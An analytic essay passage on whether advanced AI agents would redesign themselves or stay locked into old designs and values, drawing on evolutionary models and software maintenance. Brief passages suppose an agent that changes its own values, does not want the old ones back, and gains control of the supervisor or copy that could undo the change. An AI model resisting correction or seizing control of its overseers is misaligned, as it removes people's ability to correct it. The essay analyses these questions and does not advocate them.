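Premise 1 has a more general basis in theoretical biology. *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability* (Wimsatt and Schank, 2004) defines the generative entrenchment of a part as the extent to which other parts depend on it, directly or indirectly. In the simplest models, the chance that a change to a part is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on it. For example, if each dependent part has a 90% chance of still working after a change, the chance that they all still work is 35% with 10 dependent parts (0.9¹⁰) and 0.5% with 50.

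Wimsatt and Schank developed their simulations in response to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had simulated networks of 20 genes joined by 20 connections. Mutations rewired the connections at random, and selection favored networks that resembled an ideal one. After 1,000 generations, the networks had lost about 45% of their good connections. Kauffman concluded that selection could not preserve the detailed design of a large network. But he had made every connection equally important. Wimsatt and Schank made a connection more important if more genes depended on it. Their networks also lost about half of their good connections, but almost all of the lost connections were ones that fewer genes depended on.

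Entrenchment therefore protects only some of what premise 5 covers. It can preserve a clumsy component that many others rely on, but not a luxury that nothing else depends on.

Kauffman's NK model shows how interactions between parts can block improvement. In the model, a system has N parts, and how well each part works depends on its own state and the states of K others. Ten parts with two possible states each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, designs. If K is 0, a designer can improve each part separately and will always reach the best design.

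If K is 9, every part affects every other, so changing one part gives the design an unrelated new score. Each design has 10 neighbors that differ from it in one part. No single change can improve a design that scores higher than all 10. The chance that a given design is the best of these 11 is 1/11, so the expected number of such designs is

2¹⁰ / 11 ≈ 93

Only one of these is the best design of all, but a designer who accepts only single changes that improve the design can get stuck at any of the others. Kauffman and Levin roughly estimate that a designer who starts with a random design will get stuck after about three such changes.

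An agent that plans ahead can escape many of these traps by changing several parts at once:

| Parts it can change at once | Alternatives to each design | Designs it cannot improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93 |
| Up to 2 | 55 | 18 |
| Up to 3 | 175 | 6 |
| All 10 | 1,023 | 1 |

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution, which has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms are hard to reach. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel first. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts, and a system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million sets of three. Modularity helps as well. If the 10 parts formed two independent groups of five, there would be about 28 designs that no single change could improve, instead of 93. Most real programs are more modular than the fully connected case, so 93 is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

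Competition can make such traps harder to escape. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) describes hypothetical animals that need three new parts to form an eye. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food, and none is useful without the other two. If the fittest animal always wins, animals with only one part die out and eyes never evolve. Eyes can evolve only where competition is weak enough for slightly less fit animals to survive for a while. Similarly, an agent that has to match its rivals every week may not survive a redesign that slows it down for a month.

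Fierce competition could therefore keep an agent badly designed, but this does little to protect its values. If an agent could do better simply by dropping a value that holds it back, it would not be stuck with its current design, because that single change would improve it.

### How agents differ from software companies

Hanson's best evidence for rot comes from software that people maintain. An advanced agent would have much cheaper labor, which weakens premise 1's claim that redesign is costly. The Bun port was an early sign of this drop in labor costs.

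Copying may matter more than cheap labor. Suppose a change costs $20,000 to develop and saves each copy of an agent $1 a month for two years. This would lose money for one copy, but it would save a million copies $24 million. But a fault would also reach every copy. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that costs each copy $1,000, the expected loss is $50 million, and the agent should leave itself unoptimized. If the agent first tries the change on 1% of its copies, and the trial catches nine out of ten faults, the expected loss falls to about $5.5 million and the change is worth making.

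Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that losing one copy is less catastrophic if many others are running. An agent could also redesign one copy while the rest kept working. That would solve the problem of the half-built eye, as long as the agent had the resources to run a copy that produced nothing for a while.

Better records would remove one of the main causes of legacy code. An agent could write down the reason for every change it made to its scaffold, so later versions would not have to guess. It could not do this for changes to individual weights. Even for a scaffold, a full history may not show which parts help, as was the case with AIDE².

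Agents will probably also check their changes better than people do. Proofs can already rule out crashes in many programs, and an agent could compare its old and new versions on millions of tasks. But to prove that a change preserves its values, an agent would need an exact specification of them. Omohundro expected agents to write their goals down explicitly, which might provide such a specification. Today's neural networks don't contain one, so an agent based on them would have to rely on comparing versions, which covers only the situations somebody thinks to test.

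The stakes are also higher when an agent changes its own values or judgment. If a billing program goes wrong, its owner can notice and restore the old version. An agent that has damaged its own judgment may not see the problem, and one that has changed its values may not want the old ones back. An outside supervisor or an unmodified copy could still reverse the change, unless the modified agent had gained control of them.

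An advanced agent would therefore have good reason to optimize its tools, memory and calculations thoroughly, since it could test and undo those changes. It would have much more reason to leave its values alone. Premise 1 is most convincing for values, at least while they are hard to separate from the rest of the agent, and least convincing for ordinary waste.

### Replacement instead of repair

Even if old agents are too risky to repair, competitors can replace them. Hanson himself observes in the Overcoming Bias post *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that competitive fields often improve over time while each item in them rises and then falls. Old firms, for example, have trouble competing with young ones. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that needed centuries to become superintelligent would be irrelevant, because a project that started later would get there first. Developers already tend to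 train new networks instead of endlessly retraining old ones, partly because of loss of plasticity. An unoptimized agent might therefore last only until a newer competitor replaces it.

Replacement can also change which values are common without changing any individual mind. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Ems tend to be workaholics because copies of workaholics get the jobs, so the human values that survive are those of an unusual few.

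This objection defeats the argument for any feature that puts agents at a large disadvantage and that rivals can do without. It is much weaker when the disadvantage is small. If agents without a certain value grow 1% more in each generation than agents with it, they take about 70 generations to double in number relative to the others. If they grow 20% more, they take about four. Natural selection can be even slower. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death and bankruptcy as slow, inefficient forms of selection that nevertheless depend on real results. A value that causes only a small disadvantage could survive many changes of technology, though a generation of software agents might last only days.

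In *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* (Scalable Path, 2025), Hanson argues that very few software systems survive 40 to 50 years without a complete rebuild. A program can still run with its flaws for decades before it is replaced.

Sometimes nobody builds the better rival. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an aircraft monopoly that sells shoddy planes at high prices. A competitor would have to lose money for years while it built a giant factory, and the monopolist could cut its prices when the factory was half finished. A dominant agent might have similar protection, though it is probably weak at present, since several companies can afford to train leading models. It would become much stronger if one agent or government could suppress its competitors. Hanson worries that global institutions without outside rivals could persist for a very long time even as they decayed.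 But such an agent would survive because it had escaped competition, whereas premise 5 is about agents that still face it.

A better reply is that fresh rivals often inherit the same features. A new scan of a young human lacks the rigid habits an old em acquired during its life, but it has the same kind of brain and the same basic desires. The Bun port likewise kept the old program's architecture. If developers keep training new models by similar methods on much the same human writing, some values and flaws could survive many generations of models. This inheritance would last only until someone found a cheaper or more effective starting point, as Hanson assumes will happen once it becomes possible to redesign brains substantially.

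So the argument is more plausible for features that nearly all competitors share than for the peculiarities of one agent.

### Would the right things survive?

The more parts of a system rely on a feature, the harder it is to change, whether or not it is worth keeping. If nobody can redesign ems, they will keep their affection for their friends, but also the human mind's weaknesses. Yudkowsky's example of such a weakness is that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

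In the experiments with insecure code, current models' good behavior was easy to disrupt and their bad behavior was hard to remove completely, though this may not be true of models in general.

People could try to protect particular values with rules instead of relying on difficulty. Slate Star Codex points out that a researcher whose job is reviewed every year has to keep publishing minor papers, even if a longer project would lead to a major discovery. Universities can solve this by granting tenure. Similarly, a rule that bound all competing agents could stop any of them from gaining an advantage by becoming dishonest. Such a rule would need effective enforcement, and it could also protect bad practices from competition, which is Hanson's concern about global institutions.

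An agent faces a similar choice in its own design. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that "rot" covers two failures, failing to maintain a fixed form and failing to adapt to change. An agent that wants to keep its values while improving everything else has to avoid both. If its values are spread throughout the system, they will be hard to remove, but almost any large redesign could disturb them. If they are in a separate module, the agent can improve the rest more safely, but a thief or a careless successor could replace them in one step. Omohundro expects agents to make their values explicit and guard them, which would also preserve any mistakes their developers made in specifying them.
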